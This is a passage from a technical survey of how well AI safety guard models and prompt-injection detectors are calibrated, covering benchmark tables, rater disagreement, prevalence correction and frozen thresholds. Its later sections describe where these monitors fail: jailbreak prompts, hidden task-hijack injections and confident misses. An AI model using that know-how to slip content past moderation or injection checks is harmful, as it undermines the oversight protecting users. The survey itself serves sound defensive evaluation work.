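| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
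| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 11.8% | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9% | 0.119 | 0.40 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | 0.104 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 14.2% | 0.118 | 0.49 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 16.1% | 0.166 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 16.6% | 0.136 | 0.52 |
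| ShieldGemma 2B | 19.8% | 0.183 | 0.64 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 0.207 | 0.63 |

Llama Guard 4 has an ordinary ECE and Brier score but an unusually high negative log-likelihood of 1.69. A classifier that gave every input a score of 0.5 would get 0.69. The high value probably comes from a minority of errors with scores extremely close to 0 or 1, which barely affect the other two measures. Multiplying or comparing very small probabilities from Llama Guard 4 is therefore likely to give unreliable results.

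PHTest skews these results in the opposite direction from the all-harmful sets in the earlier audit. The smaller Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 72% of PHTest's harmless prompts, and its ECE was 65% there but 3% on XSTest's reply set. Llama Guard 3 rarely flags harmless prompts, and without PHTest it falls behind WildGuard, with an ECE of 9.8% against 8.8%. LLaDA-Guard still has the lowest ECE, at 7.7%.

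LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven benchmarks, and a different guard was best on each of the other six, so Lek and colleagues are generous in describing its advantage as stable across benchmarks. Its average ECE is low because its ECE was never very high on any benchmark, though it was still 16% on OpenAI's moderation set.

The study also measured the share of all examples that a guard misclassified with more than 90% confidence. This share was low for LLaDA-Guard and much higher for Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard ran in strict mode, which treats "controversial" content as unsafe, and its calibration error was highest on OpenAI's moderation set (27% for the largest version) and PHTest (24%). Loose mode might be better calibrated on both.

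Lek and colleagues did not test Granite Guardian 4.1 or Mistral's Shieldstral.

### Guards and general-purpose models on the same items

An operator could also use a general-purpose language model as a moderator. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) compared four guard models with six general-purpose models on the same items. The test set takes about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, roughly half harmful and half harmless, so that a model can't do well by flagging everything. One of the benchmarks, ToxiChat, is a set of Reddit-derived dialogues unrelated to the similarly named ToxicChat. The general-purpose models chose between option A (flag) and option B (do not flag), and Hu computed the harm score from the probabilities of the two letters.

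Among the general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of them but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Hu also computed ECE separately for each true label, harmful and harmless.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE, all items | ECE, harmful | ECE, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 8.0% | 17.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.7% | 31.0% | 6.3% |
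| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.8% | 7.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 19.5% | 25.0% | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 19.7% | 8.5% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8% | 3.0% | 73.0% |

The models in the top two rows have nearly the same ECE, but OLMo misses six times as much harmful content. Its ECE is similar despite these misses because its confidence is modest. OLMo classifies 68% of items correctly, and if it was overconfident throughout, an ECE of 12.7% puts its average confidence at about 80%, fairly close to its low accuracy. Someone choosing a moderator by overall ECE would therefore consider the two models equal.

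Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would not score zero on the split figures for harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose 100 prompts all have a harm score of 0.2 and 20 of them are harmful, so the score is exactly right. The classifier calls every prompt safe with 80% confidence. Its accuracy is 0% on the 20 harmful prompts, 80 points below its confidence, and 100% on the 80 harmless ones, 20 points above. The split figures therefore show which kind of item the confident errors fall on, and are best read alongside the miss and false-alarm rates.

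Hu did not split the guards' ECE in this way, but the other measures are available for them. These averages leave out the benchmark on everyday morality, which content guards were never meant to judge:

| System | False alarms | Misses | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (mean) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
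| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |

WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names, so their results on those benchmarks look better than they should. Without those results, the guard models' ECE averages 13%, still well below the general-purpose models' 20.5%.

But much of that gap comes from one model, Llama-3.1-8B. Without it, the general-purpose average falls to about 17%. Qwen2.5-32B on its own is at about 14%, better than Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma. The figures for general-purpose models also depend on the prompt. When Hu replaced the multiple-choice letters with "flag" and "do not flag", Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. On the morality benchmark, the same change took OLMo from missing 80% of the immoral actions to wrongly flagging 73% of the acceptable ones.

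All four guards had false-alarm rates far below the general-purpose mean, but two of them had more misses as a result. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed most of the wider range in BeaverTails (the next section deals with such mismatches between policies).

For all six general-purpose models, the confidence that the model stated in words was better calibrated than its token probabilities (4.0% against 12.7% for OLMo), but it was worse at identifying errors.

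### Why the figures disagree

Liu et al. and Lek et al. both tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on five benchmarks with the same names. The expected calibration error (ECE) reported in the later study is lower for both models on every benchmark, and on average about half as high.

| Benchmark | Llama Guard 3, Liu | Llama Guard 3, Lek | WildGuard, Liu | WildGuard, Lek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 13.9% | 7.1% | 33.8% | 20.6% |
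| ToxicChat | 14.5% | 7.7% | 19.8% | 8.0% |
| XSTest | 13.9% | 7.7% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| BeaverTails | 32.3% | 26.6% | 23.2% | 12.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 25.3% | 7.4% | 23.3% | 6.0% |

Some of the difference comes from how the items were sampled. For SafeRLHF, Liu and colleagues drew 2,000 replies at random, while Lek and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompt-reply pairs from only those prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe reply. A clear contrast between the two replies may make the labels easier to predict.

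The discrepancy on XSTest is harder to explain, because the set is small and fixed and neither team reports sampling from it. Possible causes include differences in prompt template, truncation of long texts, and numerical precision, but the two papers don't establish the cause. A difference of a few points between studies is therefore weak evidence that one guard is better calibrated than another.

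Class balance can change a guard's ECE even when its behavior stays the same. Suppose a hypothetical guard catches 60% of harmful items, clears 96% of harmless ones, and reports 95% confidence in every verdict. On a benchmark where half the items are harmful, it is right 78% of the time, so its ECE is 17%. Its ECE is 2.6% if one item in ten is harmful and 35% if all of them are.

The number of bins probably matters less for these guards, although *ConfidenceBench*, a 2026 test of confidence in general-purpose models, warns that ECE is sensitive to it. No choice of bins can bring ECE below the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, and if most confidences are above 90%, nearly all items fall into one or two bins. Hu's results differed by at most 0.3 percentage points between bins of equal width and bins holding equal numbers of items.

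Hu's 12.7% ECE for OLMo comes from pooling all the items before binning. OLMo did very badly on BeaverTails (44.6%) and well on Aegis (3.9%), and its seven separate ECEs average 17.2%. The pooled figure is lower because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Hu prefers to pool because ECE tends to come out too high on small samples, which biases the separate figures.

Some studies use a different ground truth. *ProbGuard* (2026) reports ECE and Brier scores for guards that read the first few tokens of a reply, but it compares the guards' scores with a target risk derived from the chatbot's output distribution, so its figures aren't directly comparable with these.

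A few findings hold across these studies. Average ECE is commonly around 10% or more, and *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* found a similar range, 6% to 28%, across 18 guardrails. A guard's calibration on one benchmark is a poor guide to its calibration on another. Guards with low false-alarm rates, such as Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, often miss a lot of unsafe content. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which tested 14 guards on 79,331 samples, likewise found that some larger guards missed up to 75% of it. The ranking of guards by ECE is not consistent, since Llama Guard 3 has a lower average ECE than WildGuard in one study but a higher one in the other two.

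### Where the miscalibration comes from

**Training on hard labels.** Most guards learn from "safe" or "unsafe" labels that don't show how clear each case was. The usual training loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct label rises from 0.99 to 0.999, so training pushes scores toward the extremes even on items that people would disagree about.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Hu's six general-purpose models had no special training as guards, yet all were overconfident. Na trained ResponseGuard on labels alone, yet its scores were well calibrated. LLaDA-Guard is weaker evidence because, although it also learned from safe and unsafe labels, its training compared how well each label explains the text and added a term that rewards reconstructing the text under the correct label.

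*UniGuard* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test by comparing two versions of a small guard, one trained with an extra loss term that penalises miscalibration. Each version decided an item itself when its confidence exceeded a threshold tuned on development data, and passed the other items on. On unfamiliar kinds of input, the version with the extra term decided about three quarters of the items, close to the intended share, while the version without it decided only about two fifths. The training objective evidently affects whether confidence scores can be interpreted the same way on new inputs. The experiment doesn't show how much of the original problem comes from hard labels.

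**Sensitivity to single words.** Liu and colleagues tested guard models with a blank prompt and then with the single word "unsafe". The table shows each guard's probability for "safe".

| Guard | Blank prompt | The word "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 53.1% |
| Aegis (defensive) | 29.4% | 9.5% |
| Aegis (permissive) | 53.1% | 16.5% |
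| WildGuard | 99.5% | 92.0% |

The paper concludes that one word without context can make many guards confidently predict "unsafe", but its figures show this only for Llama Guard and the two Aegis guards. Llama Guard 3 became unsure, and the other two guards still answered "safe" with high confidence. A guard that reacts less is not necessarily better calibrated. Llama Guard 2's predictions changed much less than Llama Guard 3's, but its average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts was higher. A one-word message is also an odd basis for conclusions about real conversations.

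Lek and colleagues tested the idea on full sentences by revealing XSTest prompts from left to right and recording the score after each additional 10%. Conventional guards often jumped from a low score to near certainty when an alarming phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, whereas LLaDA-Guard's score changed more gradually. A jump can be correct, because one phrase sometimes determines whether a prompt is harmful. But the conventional guards could jump just as sharply at phrases that the rest of the prompt made harmless.

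The other test used harmless prompts that contain words typical of attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. Granite Guardian's false-alarm rate rose from 1.8% with one such word to 10.6% with three, and Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5%. Granite's average confidence in these false alarms was only 61% to 71%, so they were not the very confident errors that contribute most to ECE.

Wording can also mislead in the other direction. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) audited guard training data and found almost no harmful replies that contained a refusal. It also found guards that rely on refusal wording when they judge a reply.

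**Replies classified by their prompts.** A guard model meant to classify the reply may be classifying the prompt instead. To test this, Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts from WildGuardMix and replaced every reply with a blank, which is harmless whatever the prompt. Llama Guard 3 assigned the blank reply a 62.9% probability of being safe after a safe prompt and 16.4% after an unsafe one. The difference grew with each version, from 33 percentage points in the original Llama Guard to 42 in Llama Guard 2 and 47 in Llama Guard 3.

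The later experiment by Lek and colleagues, which used real safe replies instead of blank ones, confirmed the effect for most guards. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard showed the large shifts described earlier. When the prompt was unsafe, the share of safe replies judged unsafe also rose by 21 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 and 13 for Llama Guard 4. It rose by less than half a point for NemoGuard, which, like ShieldGemma, has a separate template for replies.

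Judging a reply by its prompt is a fault, but it doesn't seem to explain much of the miscalibration on ordinary benchmarks. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are the most affected by the prompt, yet their ECE averages 7% and about 9% on the three reply sets that Lek and colleagues used. ShieldGemma is unaffected, but its ECE averages between 16% and 29%, depending on its size. Its narrow policy may well account for that. The pattern is the same on SafeRLHF, where every prompt has both a safe and an unsafe reply and so gives no clue to the right answer.

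## How labels, policies and the share of harmful traffic affect calibration

Every calibration figure so far depends on the benchmark's labels and on its mix of harmful and harmless items. If either changes, a well-calibrated guard can become badly calibrated even if its scores stay the same.

### Disagreement among raters

Most safety datasets give each item a single label, often a majority vote among three to five people. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected ratings from 104 people in the United States for each of 350 conversations in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of the conversations. In 30% only the expert label was "unsafe", and in 4% only the crowd's was. If a classifier's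 average score matched the share of conversations that the crowd's majority labelled unsafe, it would be 26 percentage points below the share that the experts labelled unsafe.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes a conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees. Of 104 raters, 61 judged it unsafe, 35 judged it safe and the rest were unsure. The majority label is "unsafe", so a guard calibrated to majority labels should score the conversation near 1, but the chance that a randomly chosen rater rates it unsafe is 0.59. That chance is 0.70 among the Black raters and 0.36 among the white raters.

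Agreement can be lower still on subtler harms. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether a reply was harmful, kappa averaged 0.31, and the raters disagreed on 27% of the 525 prompt-reply pairs. Kappa was lowest, at 0.09, for replies that expressed pity. When the same raters scored the prompts, one rater's median score was 2 and another's was 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically. They seem to have differed mainly in how strictly they scored, which has little effect on a guard's ranking but can badly distort its calibration.

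Disagreement between raters also tends to occur where thresholds matter. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harm of 150 mostly borderline prompts from 0 to 100, and the raters disagreed most on prompts of middling to high harm. WildGuard's probabilities were closer to the human ratings than its yes-or-no verdicts, with an average error of 0.364 compared with 0.403 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random guessing had an error of 0.386, so on these prompts even the probabilities predicted the human ratings only slightly better than random guessing.

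### Training on the share of raters who object

If six out of ten raters object to an item, a developer can train the model towards 0.6 instead of 1. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) compares the two approaches, mainly on a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. One hundred people labelled each item.

| Training target | Calibration error against majority labels | Calibration error against the raters' split |
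|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 3.6% | 9.0% |
| Share of raters choosing each label | 9.8% | 3.1% |

Accuracy was about the same, at 77% and 78%. Training on the share of raters who chose each label nearly tripled the calibration error by the usual measure, because a model that correctly reports a 62% split among raters looks underconfident when the majority label is treated as certain.

Kohli repeated part of the experiment on 990 DICES conversations with at least 58 raters each. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement rose from 0.44 with majority labels to 0.77 with labels that recorded how the raters split. Three raters per conversation gave 90% of the improvement in matching the raters' split, but only 62% of the improvement in telling contested conversations from clear ones, which a human-review queue depends on. Ten raters raised that 62% to 83%.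 The model was a small text classifier, and Kohli calls the safety experiment exploratory, so the figures may not carry over to guard models with billions of parameters.

The same choice arises when someone recalibrates a finished model. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made an artificial dataset in which raters split 70 to 30 on one group of items. Fitting a temperature to the majority labels cut the calibration error against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against the raters' split from 6.26% to 9.64%. The majority label was the same for every contested item, so the fit rewarded confidence near 1 where 0.70 was correct. On real image and language data, fitting to one randomly drawn rating per item worked as well as using the full split. Operators who have individual ratings therefore have good reason to keep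 them after computing the majority label.

A classifier's confidence may not show where people would disagree with it. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, used one classifier to judge whether jailbreak attempts on twelve language models had succeeded, and one person rechecked about 80 replies per model. The classifier's average confidence on a model's replies correlated only weakly with its agreement with the person (r = 0.31, not significant). With only twelve models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.3 to 0.75. Because these are averages for each model, they can't show whether the classifier was less confident on the particular replies it got wrong. Agreement correlated more strongly with jailbreak success, falling as success rose (r = -0.96), so the classifier was least reliable on the most vulnerable models.

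### Guards that enforce a different policy

A guard's verdicts may also differ from a benchmark's labels because the guard's policy covers fewer harms. Suppose a guard gives every verdict with 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time by its own policy, so its ECE is zero. Someone then tests it on 100 items, 20 of which are harmful according to the benchmark but allowed by the guard's policy. The guard labels 19 of those 20 safe, and all 19 count as errors. It gets 76 of the other 80 right. Its measured accuracy is 77%, so its ECE is 18%.

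Recalibrating on that benchmark would lower every confidence score towards 0.77, including the scores for verdicts that are right 95% of the time. ShieldGemma's high miss rate on broad benchmarks probably comes from a similar mismatch.

Guards with similar flag rates can apply different policies. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) ran three guards on replies from chatbots that look up documents before answering. On average, Llama Guard flagged 14% of the replies, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. Agreement (kappa) was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 to 0.48 between ShieldGemma and each of the other two. These figures imply that ShieldGemma passed roughly two in five of the replies that Llama Guard flagged.

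### One severity score for several policies

Ding and colleagues tested whether moving the threshold on FlexGuard's 0-to-100 risk score can adapt it to a different policy. Their benchmark, FlexBench, contains 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-reply pairs. Annotators corrected a language model's suggested labels and sorted the items into five severity tiers: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. The strict policy allows only benign items, the moderate policy also allows the low tier, and the loose policy allows everything up to the moderate tier.

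The scoring rubric's suggested thresholds for the three policies are 20, 40 and 60. Ding and colleagues also tuned thresholds on separate labelled items for both FlexGuard and the ordinary guards. The table gives F1 on prompts, and its last row is the F1 a classifier would get by flagging every prompt.

| Guard | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0% | 83.1% | 78.3% |
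| FlexGuard, thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 | 80.6% | 83.6% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 83.0% | 75.2% | 67.1% |
| WildGuard | 78.8% | 74.4% | 59.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7% | 54.0% | 56.6% |
| Flagging everything | 66.7% | 54.5% | 40.0% |

Some of the decline in F1 from the strict to the loose policy comes from the smaller share of harmful items. Half of FlexBench is benign and the other four tiers are equally common, so the harmful share falls from 50% under the strict policy to 25% under the loose one. A classifier that caught 80% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 16% of harmless ones under both policies would see its F1 drop from 82% to 70%. With the same change in harmful share, FlexGuard loses less than six points, while Qwen3Guard loses sixteen. This suggests that FlexGuard's score orders items by severity better than an ordinary harm score does.

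FlexGuard's advantage may be smaller outside FlexBench, for two reasons. Llama Guard 3's result under the strict policy is the same as it would get by flagging every prompt, so tuning for F1 probably set its threshold low enough to flag nearly all of them. FlexGuard was also trained on scores based on the same kind of severity rubric that defines FlexBench's tiers. On public benchmarks with their original labels, FlexGuard's average F1 on prompts was 84.0%, the same as Qwen3Guard's in loose mode.

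### The risk of an unfinished reply

*ProbGuard* trains a guard to estimate, from the first few steps of a reply, the chance that the finished reply will be unsafe, which is a probability by definition. To create a training target, the researchers let the chatbot continue from the same opening 16 times, and a judge model labelled each continuation. The target is the share labelled unsafe, so 4 out of 16 gives 0.25.

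Unlike FlexGuard's severity score, ProbGuard's 0.25 measures how often a particular chatbot goes on to write something unsafe after a given opening. A more cautious chatbot might do so much less often after the same opening.

After the first ten tokens of Qwen3-8B's replies to prompts from one safety dataset, ProbGuard had an ECE of 2.5%, compared with 9.8% for the best rival, a streaming version of Qwen3Guard. Part of the gap reflects a difference in what the classifiers were built to estimate, since most of the rivals were built to judge only the text they had been given. ProbGuard had the best Brier score in all nine combinations of chatbot and dataset, but the paper's claim that it was the best calibrated in all nine doesn't hold for ECE. In one combination, a rival called ShieldHead had a slightly lower ECE, 9.4% compared with 9.9%.

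ProbGuard's target reflects uncertainty about what the chatbot will write but not disagreement about what counts as harm, because a single judge model labels every continuation. On the researchers' test data, that judge wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe replies. At that error rate, an opening that never led to harm would still get an average target of about 0.06.

### Correcting scores for prevalence

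Suppose the operator accepts the benchmark's labels and policy. The scores can still be wrong in use, because many benchmarks are about half harmful and ordinary traffic usually isn't. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, the share of items that are harmful, in the data on which the scores are calibrated. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item with features $x$ is harmful are

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{p(x \mid \text{harmful})}{p(x \mid \text{harmless})}.$$

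If the prevalence changes to $\pi'$ and the last fraction stays the same, dividing the new equation by the old one gives

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

If a classifier is calibrated on a benchmark where half the examples are harmful, a score of 0.90 means the odds that an example is harmful are 9 to 1. If 1% of traffic is harmful, the prior odds fall from 1 to 1/99. The new odds are 9 × 1/99, or 0.091, and the corrected score is 0.091/1.091 = 0.083.

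| Score when 50% is harmful | 7% harmful | 1% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The correction adds the same amount to every item's log-odds, so it leaves the ranking and AUROC unchanged. It requires scores near 1 to be accurate, because at 1% prevalence it changes 0.99 to 0.50 but 0.999 to 0.91. But many guards give scores that high to items they get wrong.

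The formula assumes that only the share of harmful items changes, and that harmful and harmless items each look the same in the benchmark as in real traffic. This is often false. Some benchmarks fill their harmless half with prompts written to look dangerous, whereas most real users ask for help with recipes, spreadsheets and the like. Suppose 18% of a benchmark's harmful items score about 0.90, and 2% of its harmless ones do. If only 0.2% of harmless items in real traffic score that high, such a score is ten times as strong as evidence of harm, and the corrected score at 1% prevalence is 0.48 instead of 0.083. Real harmful requests may also be subtler than those in the benchmark, which would lower the corrected score. A policy change also breaks the assumption, because it moves items from one class to the other. Prevalence differs between types of harm, so scores for separate categories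 need separate corrections.

### The share of flags that are correct

Prevalence also determines how many of a guard's flags are correct. With recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, that share is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose a classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and 0.1% of the million messages it screens are harmful. It catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages and wrongly flags 9,990 harmless ones, so about 8% of its 10,890 flags are correct. On a benchmark where half the messages are harmful, about 99% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

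To make half the flags correct at this prevalence, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.09% without losing any recall. The safety-trained Llama model in the Apple study caught only 20% of harmful items when false alarms were limited to 0.1%, even without reasoning. Whether it is tolerable for only 8% of flags to be correct depends on how much harm each type of error does. A false alarm does much less harm if it triggers a second check than if it closes an account.

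An operator therefore needs an estimate of prevalence in their own traffic. ToxicChat's 7% comes from one public demo and is a poor guide to a homework helper or a bank's help desk. Counting flags won't do either, because the flag rate includes false alarms. If $q$ is the share of traffic flagged, then $q = r\pi + f(1-\pi)$, and so

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

Pal used this formula to examine how judge errors affect measured jailbreak success. On plain harmful requests, the most resistant models appeared to comply 1.8% of the time. A judge with a 1.8% false-alarm rate would produce the same figure even if the models had refused every request.

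The guard in the example has the same difficulty. It flags 1.089% of traffic, from which the formula recovers the true prevalence of 0.1%. If its false-alarm rate were 0.9% instead of 1%, the same flag rate would imply a prevalence of 0.21%, and at 1.1% the estimate would be negative. When harm is this rare, people have to label a large random sample of the traffic. Ten thousand messages would contain about ten harmful ones, and a count of ten is compatible with a prevalence from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

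## Calibration under jailbreaks and unfamiliar inputs

The prevalence correction assumes that harmful and harmless texts in real traffic look like those in the benchmark. Attackers deliberately violate that assumption when they write jailbreaks, and a new language or subject can also violate it. Classifiers don't give such texts uncertain scores, near the middle of the range, as often as operators need.

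### Jailbreak prompts

Liu and colleagues tested their guards on HarmBench's adversarial set, which contains 602 pairs, each made up of a jailbreak prompt and a chatbot's reply. The table compares ECE on this set with ECE on HarmBench's plain requests, for the six guards that judge both prompts and replies.

| Guard | Plain requests | Jailbreak prompts | Replies to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.1% | 69.3% | 30.8% |
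| Llama Guard 2 | 30.3% | 59.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.8% | 46.2% | 20.8% |
| Aegis (defensive) | 50.5% | 40.4% | 21.5% |
| Aegis (permissive) | 59.4% | 54.4% | 12.1% |
| WildGuard | 6.3% | 34.9% | 13.1% |

ECE averaged 51% on the jailbreak prompts and 20% on the replies. (The paper's own average of 54% for prompts leaves out WildGuard.) The same six guards averaged 22% on the ordinary reply sets, so the attacks did not visibly worsen calibration on replies. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks change prompts more than they change replies. That seems plausible, since a harmful answer looks much the same whichever prompt produced it.

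In prompt classification, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were the better calibrated guards on plain requests, with an ECE below 10%, but they lost that advantage under jailbreak attacks. The original Llama Guard was about as poorly calibrated as before, and both Aegis guards improved slightly. The plain and jailbreak sets contain different requests, so small changes in ECE mean little.

Most of WildGuard's calibration error on the jailbreak prompts came from low confidence in correct verdicts. Its F1 was 92.8%, so it was wrong on at most 13.4% of the items. Even if it had been completely certain every time it was wrong, those errors would account for only 13.4 points of its 34.9-point ECE. At least 21.5 points must therefore come from correct verdicts, which means WildGuard was on average at most 75% confident when it was right. On ordinary WildGuardMix prompts, most of its decisions had confidence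 above 90%.

If both figures describe the same verdicts, WildGuard's main fault under attack was underconfidence, whereas Liu and colleagues found overconfidence elsewhere. The paper's reliability diagrams cover other test sets, so they can't confirm this or rule it out. By contrast, the original Llama Guard's ECE of 69.3% is possible only if it misjudged at least 39% of the prompts, many of them with high confidence.

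All nine guards in the study date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have published the same test on Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard or the current Granite Guardian. Lek and colleagues measured the calibration of newer guards on ordinary benchmarks. *ProbGuard* includes six types of jailbreak, but it reports the attacks' success rates and gives no calibration figures for them.

### Replies from ten chatbots

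Liu and colleagues also grouped the adversarial replies by the chatbot that wrote them. ECE ranged from 3.0%, for HarmBench's Mistral-based classifier on replies from Qwen, to 49.4%, for Llama Guard on replies from Solar. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%.

Their explanation is that some guards were trained on replies from a single source. Aegis was trained on Mistral's replies and Llama Guard on those of internal Llama models, while WildGuard and the two HarmBench classifiers were trained on replies from a wider range of sources. This fits the averages over the ten chatbots, where ECE was between 18.6% and 20.1% for the three guards with varied training data, and between 24.8% and 31.7% for the Llama Guard and Aegis models.

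WildGuard's results on its best and worst chatbots are 28 points apart, compared with 19 for each of the Aegis guards. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because HarmBench also used the same data to validate its own classifier.

Much of the variation between chatbots may be noise, because each contributed only 33 to 69 replies, and sorting so few items into 15 bins tends to raise ECE. For example, the permissive Aegis guard had an ECE of 12.1% on the whole set but averaged 27.6% over the ten subsets. An operator who changes the main chatbot has reason to recheck the output guard's calibration, but these figures are too rough to predict how much that calibration will change.

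### Injection detectors with a frozen threshold

A prompt injection is an instruction planted in text a language model will read, such as an email or a web page, to divert the model from its task. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three injection detectors, one from the security company ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. All three are small encoder classifiers (the smallest has 22 million parameters) that look for injections, not harmful content, so the results may not carry over to guard models.

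Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one ordinary dataset, then kept it fixed across five test distributions. The first was that same dataset, used as a baseline. The next two hid instructions in documents. Some of these instructions inserted harmful content, such as a scam, and others only hijacked the model's task. The fourth contained jailbreak prompts, and the fifth contained only harmless prompts with attack-like words. For comparison, Biswas tested a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, the same way.

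| | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Miss rate** | | | | |
| Direct injections (baseline) | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% | 31.2% |
| Hidden, harmful content | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% | 46.7% |
| Hidden, task hijack | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 80.5% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| **False-alarm rate** | | | | |
| Harmless documents | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
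| Harmless prompts with attack-like words | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% | 2.9% |

The threshold that gave a 1% false-alarm rate on the original data gave rates from 0.1% to 46% on other data. The miss rates of the three encoders ranged from 0.01 to 0.97.

To measure how confident the misses were, Biswas defines severity as

$$S = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}(1 - p_i),$$

where $M$ is the set of missed attacks and $p_i$ is the score of attack $i$. Three misses with scores of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.010 have an average score of 0.005 and a severity of 0.995. The three encoders' severity was at least 0.99 wherever Biswas reports it. It is missing for the larger Prompt Guard on jailbreaks, where there were only four misses.

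This result is less striking because the encoders' thresholds were so low, between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack must score below the threshold $t$, so severity can't be lower than $1 - t$, which guarantees a severity above 0.97 for these encoders. Biswas acknowledges this, and adds that the average score of the misses was between 0.001 and 0.007, well below the threshold in most cases. For the larger Prompt Guard, however, the guaranteed minimum is 0.996 and the measured values are 0.998 and 0.999. Severity would be more informative for a detector with a threshold near 0.5.

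The detectors missed attacks for two different reasons. On task hijacks, the Qwen model missed 80.5% of attacks but had an AUROC of 0.909, so it still ranked most attacks above most harmless documents. Its threshold was too high for that kind of text, and a lower one could help. ProtectAI's AUROC on the same attacks was 0.424, slightly worse than chance, so a new threshold could not fix the problem. When Biswas reset ProtectAI's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless documents, it missed 99.3% of the attacks.

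Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found that the ProtectAI detector did well or badly depending on the unfamiliar dataset. On a standard set of injections, it had a higher AUROC and a higher recall at a 1% false-alarm rate than the study's own leading models. When the harmless half of a dataset consisted of prompts with attack-like wording, it caught no attacks at that rate. A simple word-frequency model had the best F1 on that dataset, although it had been among the weakest on harmful requests from HarmBench.

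### How rare attacks vanish from the pooled ECE

Biswas also proves that confident misses can have almost no effect on ECE when attacks are rare. The proof applies to ECE computed from harm scores over all items together, which Biswas calls pooled ECE. Write $y_i = 1$ if item $i$ is an attack and 0 if it is harmless. A bin $B_b$ then contributes

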